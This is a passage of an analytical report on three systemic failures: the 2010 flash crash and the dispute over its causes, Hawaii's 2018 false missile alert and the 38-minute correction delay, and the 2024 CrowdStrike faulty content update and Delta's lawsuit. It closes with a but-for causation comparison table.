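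The one-cent prices came from *stub quotes*. Market makers who had to offer both a buying and a selling price at all times could use prices so extreme that they never expected anyone to accept them, such as one cent or $100,000. Once the ordinary offers to buy were gone, an investor's instruction to sell at the best available price was matched with one of these. In preliminary figures, SEC staff (2010) counted 11,510 trades at price falls of 90% to 100%, compared with fewer than 3,000 at falls of 60% to 90%. This pattern fits a gap in the order book better than a steady decline in what investors thought the companies were worth.

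Only a small part of the day's trading took place at such prices. About 2 billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. But at least 20,000 trades, in over 300 stocks and funds, were at prices at least 60% away from that price, and many of these trades came from ordinary investors.

After the close, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator, FINRA, agreed to cancel all of these trades. The SEC told Congress later that month that the cancellations covered 286 securities, but the final report put the number at more than 300. Some options exchanges cancelled trades too. CME cancelled no futures trades, and no participant there had reported making a trade in error.

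The cancellations undid many of the worst losses, but the exchanges chose the 60% threshold only after the crash. An investor who sold at 59% below the earlier price kept a loss that the exchanges would have undone at 61%. Uncertainty about cancellations may also have made the crash worse. If a firm bought a $40 share at $10 and sold it at $30, the exchange would cancel the purchase but let the sale stand, leaving the firm owing a share it no longer had. Firms gave this risk as one of their reasons for staying out of the market.

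### The dispute over the cause

The CFTC and SEC staff concluded that a large automated sale set off the crash in a market already under stress. Chilton said there was "no one culprit", though he also described the markets as going into shock when the sale began.

CME objected, noting that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume. Waddell & Reed accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly, but its figures are compatible with the regulators'.

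The program contributed much more to the pressure on prices than its 5% share of volume implies. Most of the volume in those minutes came from traders who bought and sold again almost immediately and hardly changed the balance between buyers and sellers. The regulators' staff looked separately at investors who wanted to hold or give up a position for longer. In the first 13 minutes, the sellers in this group sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and the buyers bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000, which was about two fifths of that selling and more than the gap of 30,000 between sales and purchases. There might still have been a gap without the program, because some buyers came in only when the price fell.

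Another reason the program's share was low in the steepest minutes is that it aimed for 9% of the *previous* minute's volume. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, 9% of the earlier minute's volume would be only 4.5% of the later minute's.

CME's point about timing is harder to answer. In the five or six minutes after the pause, the program sold about 40,000 contracts. That was roughly 7,000 a minute, compared with 2,700 a minute before the pause, yet prices rose. The speed of its selling therefore cannot explain the fall by itself, and the number of willing buyers must have mattered a great deal. This supports the regulators' emphasis on thin market depth, but weakens any account in which the order alone caused the fall.

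#### High-frequency traders

In the 2014 version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had made the crash worse but had not caused it, although many investors blamed high-frequency trading in general. The study used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. High-frequency traders' computers could detect when the last offers at a price were about to be taken. The traders took those offers ahead of slower traders and then traded at the next price, which sped up a price movement that had already begun. This had little lasting effect on calm days, but on May 6 they also sold off their own holdings when few buyers were left.

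The later journal version is more cautious about high-frequency traders' contribution. It compares each second's price change with the change in traders' holdings, and finds that the relationship for high-frequency traders was the same during the crash as on the three days before, while the relationship for slower market makers changed. The two versions don't contradict each other, because an unchanged strategy can do more harm when conditions deteriorate.

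The study is not fully independent of the official account. Its lead author had worked for the CFTC, and the regulators based part of their narrative on an early draft. Other researchers could not easily repeat the analysis because the CFTC closed academic access to the data after the first results came out.

#### Warnings before the sale, and a broken link between markets

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara studied the hours before the crash using their measure, VPIN, which divides trading into blocks of equal volume and tracks the imbalance between buying and selling in each. A persistent imbalance suggests that intermediaries may be trading with people who know more than they do, which gives them a reason to withdraw. The three economists called this "order-flow toxicity" and, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, found abnormal levels of it well before the crash. If they are right, conditions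 were deteriorating before the program started, and the order looks more like a trigger than a full explanation. But abnormal levels do not show that the market would have crashed without the order.

Arbitrage normally gives someone selling E-minis indirect access to buyers of SPY and of the underlying shares. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen found suggestive evidence that this link between futures and shares had broken down, which left Waddell & Reed dependent on the buyers in one market and made its sale very expensive. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen argued for watching the link more closely to get early warning.

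The regulators' report describes arbitrage mainly as the way the fall spread to the share market, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the damage came when arbitrage stopped working. Both could be true if arbitrage firms first spread the pressure and then withdrew when prices moved too fast to follow.

Menkveld and Yueshen, whose data came partly from Waddell & Reed, also answered an objection from the market-data company Nanex. Nanex had argued that the program only placed offers and waited for others to accept them, which would have made it a less plausible cause. They found that about half the program's orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best price available.

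#### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, five years after the crash, the authorities put forward another cause. CAIA's *Authorities Offer Revisionism About Flash Crash* (2015) reported that the CFTC's complaint against Navinder Sarao and his company became public on April 21, alongside criminal charges. Sarao had allegedly spoofed the market by placing large orders to sell E-minis at prices too high for anyone to accept. These orders made supply look heavier than it was, so that other traders might lower their prices. Government experts argued that such orders significantly affected prices and had contributed to the crash.

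Aldrich and his co-authors tested this with the full E-mini order book, recorded to the thousandth of a second. They found an unusual surplus of sell orders some way from the market price in the hour before the crash, consistent with the allegations. But on the several days they sampled, surpluses that far from the current price had almost no relationship with later price changes. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash and thought neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

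Researchers could not completely rule out Navinder Sarao's orders as a cause of the crash. Some trading programs might have looked for signals in orders far from the current price, and nobody outside the firms concerned knows how those programs worked. Sarao's guilty plea in 2016 established that he had broken the law, but not whether the market would have crashed without him.

#### What the evidence settles

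The sale was real and unusually fast, and it accounted for a large part of the net selling before the low. High-frequency traders held far too few contracts to have supplied the original selling pressure, but they traded with each other in a way that raised volume and at times pushed prices down faster. The evidence that Sarao was a main cause is weak.

It is less clear that the order was necessary. Aldrich and his co-authors found the official explanation consistent with their data and built a simulation in which a large sale in poor conditions produces a flash crash. A simulation can show that an explanation is possible, but not that it is the only one. They also compared May 6 with August 9, 2011, another tense day, when CME handled more electronic messages than on any day before. Prices followed a similar path during the same hour of the afternoon, except that August 9 had no sudden fall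 and rebound. Heavy message traffic and nervous investors were therefore not enough to cause a crash, but one comparison cannot show what else was needed. Aldrich and his co-authors thought the market on May 6 was so close to its limits that any of millions of actions might have started the fall.

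## Hawaii, 2018: a false missile alert that could not be recalled

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, an officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency answered "yes" to a question on his screen and sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. It is less clear what he believed when he clicked. His colleagues knew within a minute or two that the alert was false, but the agency took more than half an hour to correct it over the same network.

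### From one click to every phone

Hawaii's officers wrote their alerts in AlertSense, a commercial program. AlertSense sent each finished alert to the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), a gateway that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) operates. IPAWS passed the alert simultaneously to Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA), which sends messages to cell phones, and the Emergency Alert System (EAS), which interrupts television and radio.

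No person checked the message after it left the officer's screen. IPAWS checks that each alert comes from an authorised sender, but not that it is true. *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, counted 1,030 authorities with access to the gateway and 24 federal employees to oversee it. FEMA officials said that if a county sent a thunderstorm warning when it meant a flood warning, only the county would know.

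McGinnis testified that neither network gives the phone companies and broadcasters that receive an alert any discretion to question it. The four national carriers and most stations relayed this one within seconds. The stations that failed to relay it had not set their equipment to forward such messages automatically, and by April the industry was correcting that setting. The correction makes sense for a real attack, but the lack of automatic forwarding was the only thing that had kept the false alert off some channels.

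The network was fast because a missile from North Korea would have left roughly 12 to 15 minutes of warning, and every check would have used up some of that time. State officials told DHS OIG that IPAWS had worked flawlessly, and by the standard of its design they were right. Any protection against a mistaken alert had to come before someone sent it.

### A drill that used the live system

The agency had been preparing for a North Korean attack since April 2017. Bruce Oliveira, a retired general who investigated the accident for the state, counted 26 earlier rehearsals of the missile checklist (*False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, 2018). Six missile drills took place in the eight days before the accident, far more than is normal for such agencies, according to an Associated Press story in Civil Beat.

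*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a presentation to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) by one of its attorneys, is the fullest early account of the morning. The supervisor of the midnight shift had already run one drill without incident. He decided to repeat it, unannounced, for the incoming day shift, because it would be hard to respond well during a shift change. He told the day supervisor, who thought the drill was for the outgoing staff and so was not in the room to supervise when it began.

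At 8:05 the midnight supervisor called the day shift's officers, pretended to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle departed from the drill procedure by using the script for a real attack, including the sentence "this is not a drill".

On the checklist that Oliveira reproduced, officers were to simulate almost every step, including sounding the sirens, calling the counties and closing the emergency centre's steel doors. The exception was step 3, activating the alert system, which was labelled "actual". An officer had to log in to AlertSense and send a test message, which would go no further than FEMA's gateway. Every drill that followed this checklist therefore put an officer one menu choice away from sending a real alert.

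The menu listed test messages and live ones together. When the officer picked the live missile alert, the program displayed the same prompt it used for tests: "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" He used the same log-in for tests and live alerts, and the program did not show him the alert's text again before he confirmed. Wiley noted that other agencies commonly kept live alerts in a separate application or behind a separate choice at log-in, and some software marked tests with colours or watermarks.

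No agency-wide rule required a second person to approve the message. Some shifts required two people, according to the state's wider review of its emergency planning, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), but the software could not enforce this. The agency had been using AlertSense for about a month, and many of the staff thought their training on it was inadequate.

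### A wrong click or a mistaken belief

In the first official explanation, Governor David Ige told reporters that day that an "employee pushed the wrong button", as quoted in Fortune's *Hawaii Missile Alert Was Caused by Human Error, Officials Say* (2018). But the officer who sent the alert wrote in a statement shortly afterward that he had done so on purpose. He had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and he thought the attack was real.

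The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so at the end of January its investigators could not say whether they believed him. Wiley pointed out that he had correctly remembered the words "this is not a drill". This is only modest evidence for his account, since someone who had understood the drill and clicked on the wrong line would have heard those words too. The officer later said that a colleague had switched the call to speakerphone partway through. That would explain why he missed the first "exercise", but not why he missed the last one.

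The other staff in the room told Oliveira they had clearly heard "exercise" at both ends of the message. They also said the officer had worried them for more than ten years and had confused drills with real events at least twice. These statements damaged his reputation, and the agency dismissed him, but they make his account more plausible, because someone with that history could well have made the same mistake again. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the FCC's final report in April accepted his account. Overall, the evidence favours his version, though it rests heavily on his own word.

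The two versions call for different fixes. If the officer had clicked on the wrong line, a better screen might have prevented the alert. Oliveira recommended a prompt that names the action, such as "Are you sure you want to send a 'Real World Ballistic Missile Alert'?" An officer who thought a missile was coming would have read that and clicked "yes". A separate test program would not have stopped him either, because he would have opened the live one. To stop him, the agency needed a drill script that nobody could mistake for an attack, or a colleague with the power to refuse. McGinnis argued that a second sign-off would have prevented the alert because only the one officer had misunderstood. That holds for that morning, but a recording that mixed both messages could just as easily have misled two officers.

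### Cancelling, recalling and correcting

The table follows Wiley's times, with additions from the state's investigation and, for 8:19, the Congressional Research Service. The official timelines differ by a minute or so in places.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the live alert |
| 8:08 | His own phone sounds the alarm |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false, and staff tell the counties |
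| 8:10 | The director confirms with Pacific Command that there is no missile |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert |
| 8:19 | Representative Tulsi Gabbard posts "FALSE ALARM" on Twitter |
| 8:20 | The agency posts its first public denial on social media |
| 8:24 | The governor shares the agency's denial |
| 8:26 | The agency calls FEMA and gets no answer |
| 8:30 | The agency reaches FEMA |
| 8:31 | A manager logs in to write a correction |
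| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones, television and radio |

The cancellation at 8:12 instructed the equipment of broadcasters and phone companies to stop retransmitting the alert. A phone that was switched on or came back into range at 8:15 would not receive it. But people who had already received the alert still had it on their screens, with nothing to indicate that the agency had withdrawn it.

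The system had no recall function to remove the message from those screens. The remaining option was to send a second alert stating that the first was false, but Oliveira found that the checklist had no procedure for such a correction.

A co-worker told the officer to cancel the alert, but he sat at the terminal without responding, apparently confused, until another colleague took his mouse and cancelled it.

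### Where the 38 minutes went

The staff spent the first five minutes discovering the error and cancelling the alert. For the next 14 minutes, until the first call to FEMA, they phoned counties and broadcasters one at a time, answered callers and posted on social media. The checklist had no step for informing the agency's press officer, who heard about the false alert when he phoned a manager at 8:18. The governor had known since 8:09 but said he could not post earlier because he did not know his Twitter password. Neither Wiley's timeline nor Oliveira's shows anyone starting a correction through the alert system during this period.

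The agency spent another five minutes, from 8:26 to 8:31, choosing an event code, the label that identifies the type of alert to broadcasters' equipment. There was no code for withdrawing a warning, and the agency did not want to reuse the false alert's code, so it settled on "Civil Emergency Message". Courtney Harrington, who chaired the state committee on emergency broadcasts, was impatient with this difficulty and said "Pick one" in TV Technology's *Missile Launch False Alarm Reveals Warning System Flaws*.

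FEMA's role was smaller than the first accounts implied. A statement that day from the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) said the correction followed "authorization" from FEMA, but the state needed none, and FEMA later asked for a change to similar wording. Once the state and FEMA were on the phone, they agreed on the code within 45 seconds. Oliveira concluded that the state agency had mistakenly thought it had to consult FEMA. Staff told DHS OIG that they had known they could act alone but wanted advice after such a serious mistake. In either case, consulting FEMA delayed the correction by a few minutes at most.

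Writing the message of about 15 words and sending it to phones took the last 14 minutes. The manager was working over a remote connection and had to build a template because none existed.

A prepared correction could have gone out with the cancellation at about 8:12. The FCC, in a preliminary report quoted by Maui Now, held the lack of preparation "largely responsible" for the delay. This was a latent fault. According to Oliveira, the agency's planning branch had already identified the need for an "all clear" message, and the delay would not have happened if the agency had developed one in the preceding two months. By the end of the day of the accident, the agency had a quick way to issue cancellations.

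The many rehearsals did not reveal this gap, probably because they focused on issuing a warning. The drill on January 13 ended after step 7 of 20. The steps for standing down came last and covered a real missile that missed Hawaii or failed to arrive. Three formal exercises in December had ended with a written review that did not mention the problem either.

### The cascade among people

The automated systems sent out the false warning within seconds. People then spread it further by calling relatives and posting it online, and tried to find out whether it was true. More than 5,000 calls overwhelmed the 911 system on Oahu, the most populous island, according to MPR News' *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency* (2018). So many people called the agency that some could not get through, while its staff were using telephones to spread the denial.

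This is why stopping the source achieved less than it would have at Knight. Cancelling the alert at 8:12 stopped the machines, but people were still acting on what they had read, and only new information could change that.

Unlike the network, people could also doubt the message. Richard Ling and Brett Oppegaard later surveyed 418 people and found that 28% had at first believed the alert, 45% had been unsure and 27% had not believed it. Some were sceptical because they heard no sirens.

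Honolulu's mayor said early on that there had been no major emergencies during the false alarm, though this was not a count of injuries. One man reportedly had a heart attack minutes after saying goodbye to his children, and survived.

Two studies used Twitter to examine the public's reaction. The first, *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, by Murthy, Krishna and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (2019), drew on 127,125 posts. It analysed the 14,530 that were neither reposts nor quotations, with 5,880 from the 38 minutes before the correction and 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was real and expressed fear. Afterwards they were still afraid, but they also blamed the authorities, complained that they had not known how to shelter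 and doubted that they could trust the next warning.

The CDC team used its own judgement to sort the posts and acknowledged that it might have misread their tone. It searched by keyword rather than location, so the sample probably includes people who were not in Hawaii. It also left out reposts, which made up 54% of the original collection and would have shown more directly how the warning and its denials spread.

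Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver estimated the alert's effect on residents from 1.2 million posts by 14,830 people who probably lived in Hawaii, according to UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert*. The posts ran from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it. Expressed anxiety rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the correction, or about 9% over the 38 minutes. For some people it stayed high for at least two days, even though 35,000 users had reposted early denials from the agency and a member of Congress. Some people did not know whether to believe those denials.

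The British Psychological Society reported that the rise in anxiety lasted longest among people who had seemed least anxious beforehand. The study inferred anxiety from the words people used on Twitter rather than from medical diagnoses, and it could not cover anyone who stayed off the site. In ISHN's *How we react to stress*, Jones said only that the lingering anxiety may affect some people's health.

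## CrowdStrike, July 2024: one faulty file sent to millions of computers

CrowdStrike, like Hawaii's emergency agency, had built a channel to reach many recipients quickly, because a slow response to an attack might come too late. On July 19, 2024, it used that channel to send customers a file that crashed their computers.

Most of the technical account comes from CrowdStrike, which already faced lawsuits when it published its analysis that August. Its description of the code is fairly credible, because outsiders could examine the software on millions of customers' machines. The company wrote much less about why it had released some kinds of update more cautiously than others.

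### A security program inside the kernel

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called the Falcon *sensor* on each computer they want to protect. It monitors activity, such as programs starting or files changing, for patterns that suggest an attack. It can also block programs it identifies as malicious.

Part of the sensor runs in the Windows *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, devices and all other programs. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, this lets the sensor see activity across the whole machine and stop malicious software from being saved to the disk. It also lets the sensor load early enough in start-up to catch malware that launches before ordinary programs do.

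An error in the kernel also does more damage than one in an ordinary program. If an ordinary program tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access, Windows closes that program and the others keep running. Kernel code isn't separated from the operating system in this way. After an invalid read there, the rest of the system may no longer be sound, so Windows halts the whole machine and shows a blue error screen. A small fault in CrowdStrike's software could therefore take down a hospital's records or an airline's check-in desk, even though the software had nothing to do with either.

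### Two kinds of update

CrowdStrike updated its customers' computers in two ways, one of which was to release new versions of the sensor software. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company tried each new version on its own computers, then gave it to early adopters, and then offered it to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

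The other kind was a *content file*, which CrowdStrike calls a channel file. It contains rules for what the sensor should look for. CrowdStrike sent these files from its own servers several times a day so that the sensor could recognise new attacks without new software. Unlike the software, they were not released in stages, and a customer who chose to stay two software versions behind still received the latest content.

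CrowdStrike correctly stressed that a content file is configuration data and contains no program code. This gave customers little protection, because code in the kernel read the data and acted on it. For Microsoft's certification programme, CrowdStrike submitted each new version of the sensor with the content files that existed at the time, so the tests could not cover a file written months later.

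CrowdStrike had good reason to send updates quickly. If attackers start using a new technique at noon, a customer who gets the new rule the next day is exposed until then. It is less clear how much speed mattered on July 19. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* describes the file as aimed at methods newly observed in cyberattacks, while the later review says it was meant to gather data on *possible* new techniques. If the review is right, a few hours' delay would probably have done customers little harm.

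### Twenty inputs and a twenty-first field

The rules in the faulty file concerned *named pipes*, which programs on a Windows computer use to exchange data. Attackers' tools use them too. CrowdStrike added a way to check them in version 7.11 of the sensor, released on February 28, 2024.

The check worked like a form with blank fields, which CrowdStrike's engineers defined once, as part of the sensor. They could then write any number of rules by filling in the fields, and send them out in a content file called Channel File 291. Whenever Windows reported activity on a named pipe, the sensor collected facts about it, called *inputs*, and compared each with the corresponding field of a rule.

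The form had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 inputs. (The company's *Executive Summary* (2024) puts this a little differently and describes the update as having provided 21 inputs to a sensor that expected 20. The update actually contained a rule for a 21st input, and the input itself did not exist.)

The mismatch caused no problem as long as the 21st field held a *wildcard*, a symbol that matches any value, because the sensor did not have to look up the input. On July 19 CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which had a specific value in the 21st field. The next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, the sensor tried to fetch an input that was not there.

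A smaller example shows what happened next. An *array* is a row of values stored side by side in memory, and programmers usually number the positions from 0. Suppose the sensor supplies three inputs and a rule tries to read a fourth.

| Position | What is stored there |
|---|---|
| 0 | Address of the first input |
| 1 | Address of the second input |
| 2 | Address of the third input |
| 3 | Not part of the array: whatever happens to come next in memory |

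Each entry is an address, a number that shows where in memory the actual text is. The sensor reads the entry and then goes to that address:

```
position = 3                       # the rule asks for a fourth input

# without a bounds check
address = inputs[position]         # picks up unrelated data
text = read_memory(address)        # invalid address: Windows halts

# with a bounds check
if position < number_of_inputs:
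    text = read_memory(inputs[position])
else:
    ignore_rule()
```

This is an *out-of-bounds read*. Some programming languages block such reads automatically, but this part of the sensor was written in C++, where programmers must add the check themselves in ordinary array code. CrowdStrike's code lacked the *bounds check* in the second version, which is a single comparison.

CrowdStrike published the contents of one crashed computer's memory, which show an array of 20 valid addresses followed by a 21st value that looks like an address but isn't a valid one. The code checked whether the address was zero, which would have meant an empty entry, and would have skipped the read if so, but it didn't check whether the position was inside the array.

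### Why the tests found nothing

The mismatch stayed in the sensor for nearly five months. CrowdStrike tested the new check during development and again on March 5, when it released the first rule. It released three more in April. All four worked, and the company later listed their success among its reasons for trusting the rules it released on July 19.

The successes were little evidence that the 21st field worked, because every earlier rule had a wildcard there. The rules in the 12 automated test cases that CrowdStrike ran during development also had one. The stress test in March used a rule designed to match any possible value, so it could not reveal the fault. Only a narrower rule would have made the sensor look up the missing input.

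CrowdStrike also ran each new rule through a program called the Content Validator before release. The validator compared the rule with the definition of the form, which listed 21 fields, so a rule that used the 21st field passed. But the definition was wrong about what the sensor supplied, so the validator could confirm that a rule matched the written specification but not that a computer could run it.

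Running the file on one ordinary Windows machine would very probably have exposed the fault, since programs use named pipes all the time and the next use triggered the crash. The Stack criticised CrowdStrike for relying on the validator instead of testing how updates behaved on real computers. This criticism is stronger than most judgements made in hindsight, because CrowdStrike could have run such a test without suspecting the 21st field.

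### Withdrawn in 78 minutes, repaired by hand

CrowdStrike did not release content files in stages, so any Windows computer running version 7.11 or later of its software could receive the faulty file as soon as it was online. If Microsoft's estimate of 8.5 million devices is right, an average of about 109,000 received it in each of the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it. Each crashed computer got the fault directly from CrowdStrike, not from another computer, and the failure then spread to the services that depended on those computers.

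CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 12:09 a.m. in Atlanta, which was early afternoon in Sydney. A computer in Atlanta that was off overnight and came on after 1:27 a.m. never received it. Machines that run all night, as many in hospitals and airports do, could receive it.

CrowdStrike corrected the error by releasing a newer version of the same file. Its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* explained that a computer was safe once it had a version from 05:27 UTC or later, which the sensor would use instead of the faulty one. A computer that stayed running long enough after a restart could download the newer version by itself.

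Many computers kept crashing before they could download the correction. The sensor had saved the faulty file to disk, and each time the computer started, the sensor loaded early and read the file again. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes more than 8 million machines as caught in such loops, although CrowdStrike's statement implies that some recovered without help. For the rest, someone had to start Windows in a reduced mode that did not load the sensor, and delete the file. Digital Health Insights also reported that many systems needed manual repairs, which prolonged the downtime.

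The repair took much longer than the error because CrowdStrike could send a file to millions of computers with one action, but its customers often had to repair them one at a time. A computer in a locked cabinet at an airport needed a technician with access to it. Knight could have ended its accident by disconnecting one system, but by the time CrowdStrike withdrew its file, its customers had to do most of the remaining work.

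On July 24, the number of sensors online was more than 97% of its level in the week before the update, and by July 29 it had reached 99%, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete by July 29.

The July 24 figure is less reassuring than it looks because it is a share of all Windows sensors, not only those on crashed machines. If 10 of a company's 100 protected computers crashed and 97 were online five days later, three of the 10 would still be down, or 30% of the machines that needed repair. CrowdStrike's reports do not give the number of sensors that crashed, so nobody can calculate this share for the actual outage from them. An online sensor also shows only that the computer is running, and an airline may still have crews and aircraft in the wrong cities.

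### Counting the harm

Microsoft's figure of 8.5 million affected computers is an estimate, and CrowdStrike's root cause analysis gives no count of its own. Many later accounts use the same number or round it, but they probably all rely on Microsoft, so they don't independently confirm the estimate.

Estimates of the money lost are rougher. Digital Health Insights put the cost at $5 billion to $10 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, and close to $2 billion for health care. The second figure may be part of the first, so adding them could count some losses twice. The Fortune 500 estimate also leaves out small businesses, most public bodies and companies based in other countries. The worldwide cost was therefore probably higher than the Fortune 500's actual losses, but the available estimates do not show by how much.

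Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, compared with about 1,500 at United Airlines, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Reports of the number of Delta passengers affected range from more than 1 million to 1.4 million. 2LT reported that Delta put its lost revenue and extra expenses at $550 million, less $50 million that it saved on fuel. The net figure of about $500 million deserves some caution because it comes from a company seeking damages.

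Both airlines received the same file, so the difference between them suggests that a customer's own systems and recovery plans strongly influenced the harm. The comparison does not show how strongly, because the airlines may have run the sensor on different numbers of computers, or on more or less important systems.

#### Hospitals

In a 2025 study in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*, researchers at the University of California San Diego found disruptions to digital services at 759 or more US hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. They counted 1,098 disrupted services, of which 239 were for patients or their care, 169 were for running the hospital and 58 were for research. The other 632, more than half, fit none of these groups.

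These figures are better evidence of how widely the outage spread than of how much harm it did. They count services that stopped working, and a hospital with good paper procedures might lose several without harming anyone. Timing alone also doesn't prove that CrowdStrike's software caused every disruption, since some hospital services fail on any given day.

At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff recorded patients' care on paper, according to Healthcare Brew. Staff still had to update the electronic records after the computers were working again, so CrowdStrike's percentages would not include this work.

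### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published on August 6, 2024, lists six weaknesses and the company's fix for each. Some of the fixes were scheduled for after that date.

| Weakness | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of inputs when CrowdStrike built the sensor | The build tools now make this comparison | In use from July 27 |
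| The sensor had no bounds check | The sensor checks the position before reading, and supplies all 21 inputs | Check written by July 25, general release due by August 9 |
| Tests used only a wildcard in the 21st field | Automated tests put a specific value in every field | Done by August 6 |
| The validator relied on a wrong definition | It rejects rules that need more inputs than the sensor supplies | Due by August 19 |
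| New rules went out without a test in the part of the sensor that reads them | Every new rule gets a test | Done by August 6 |
| Content files had no staged release | CrowdStrike releases them in stages, and customers can choose where and when to install them | Done by August 6 |

CrowdStrike wrote the first of these fixes on the day of the accident, which shows that the check took little work once someone knew what to look for. The same tool confirmed that none of the sensor's other forms had the wrong number of inputs. The company also hired two outside firms to review its code and committed to working with Microsoft on moving more security functions out of the kernel.

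According to CrowdStrike, the Channel File 291 scenario can no longer recur. The claim is believable but narrow, because the first four changes mostly guard against mismatched or missing inputs. The last two matter more for the next accident because they could reveal a kind of fault nobody has thought of. A test on a real machine catches a file that crashes it, whatever the reason. If the test doesn't reproduce customers' conditions, a staged release still gives the company a chance to stop before most customers have the file. Neither helps much with a fault that stays hidden until after the last stage.

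Customers' new control over content files also has a drawback. An airline that waits a day lets others discover any fault, but goes without the newest protection that day. If every customer waited, nobody would discover the fault early, so the arrangement depends on some customers installing the files first.

### Delta's lawsuit

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on October 25, 2024. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta accused the company of sending out the update without even minimal testing or a staged release, and of installing it on Delta's computers without the airline's knowledge or consent. CrowdStrike replied that their contract allowed it to update those computers. According to ASIS International, CrowdStrike also sued in federal court, asking for a ruling that it owes Delta only what the contract provides.

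How much Delta could recover depends heavily on that contract. CrowdStrike's lawyer said he expected the court either to find Delta's case weak or to cap the damages at a few million dollars, about one hundredth of what Delta says it lost. Delta claims *gross negligence*, a much more serious lack of care than an ordinary mistake. That claim could avoid the cap, because Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse gross negligence.

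On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Reuters quoted her as noting Delta's argument that a test on one computer would have detected the error. Accounts of the rest of the ruling conflict. ch-aviation reported that all claims could proceed except two that Delta had withdrawn, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reported that she had dismissed claims including fraud, product liability and deceptive business practices. CrowdStrike wrote in a filing that its motion to dismiss was granted in part and denied in part.

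The ruling is weak evidence of who will win, because at that stage a Georgia judge has to let a claim continue unless it is certain to fail, and Delta had not yet had to prove anything. Delta's evidence on the missing staged release looks strong, because CrowdStrike has acknowledged that it introduced staged releases for content files only after the outage. Delta will have more trouble showing that CrowdStrike caused all of the loss. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have blamed Delta's slow recovery on its outdated computer systems and its refusal of help, and United's much smaller number of cancellations gives that argument some support.

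According to *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal note in CrowdStrike's annual report of March 2026, the two sides were still gathering evidence. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in June 2026 that Delta's suit and CrowdStrike's were both pending.

So far CrowdStrike has paid for only a small part of the harm. Its expenses from the accident, after expected insurance payments, were about $178 million over two financial years, according to the same annual report. This figure excludes the special terms it offered customers to keep their business, but it is still much less than Delta alone says it lost. Unlike at Knight, most of the known losses fell on customers and on people who had never dealt with the company, such as airline passengers.

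Passengers have had little success recovering money from CrowdStrike. A federal court in Texas dismissed their proposed class action in June 2025. In September 2026, one of them asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, according to *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026). Passengers suing Delta won permission in January 2026 to pursue some claims that a judge had earlier dismissed, according to *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026).

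## How far a single action was the cause

Delta argues that testing CrowdStrike's faulty file on one computer would have caught the fault. Lawyers assess such claims about what would have happened otherwise with the *but-for test*, which counts a condition as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test is also a quick way to check whether one action caused each of the four disasters.

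| Case | Trigger | Other conditions the accident needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | A fund company starts a selling program | Few buy orders in the market; a program with no minimum price or duration; intermediaries who could hold only a few thousand contracts |
| Knight | Customer orders with the reused flag reach the eighth server | Power Peg still on that server; a share counter moved in 2005; an old flag with a new meaning; no check on the number of orders leaving the router |
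| Hawaii | An officer answers "yes" to a prompt | A drill recording that included "this is not a drill"; a drill that used the live system; no second person to approve the alert |
| CrowdStrike | The company releases a content file | A form with 21 fields and code with 20 inputs; no bounds check; tests that used only wildcards; no trial on a real machine |

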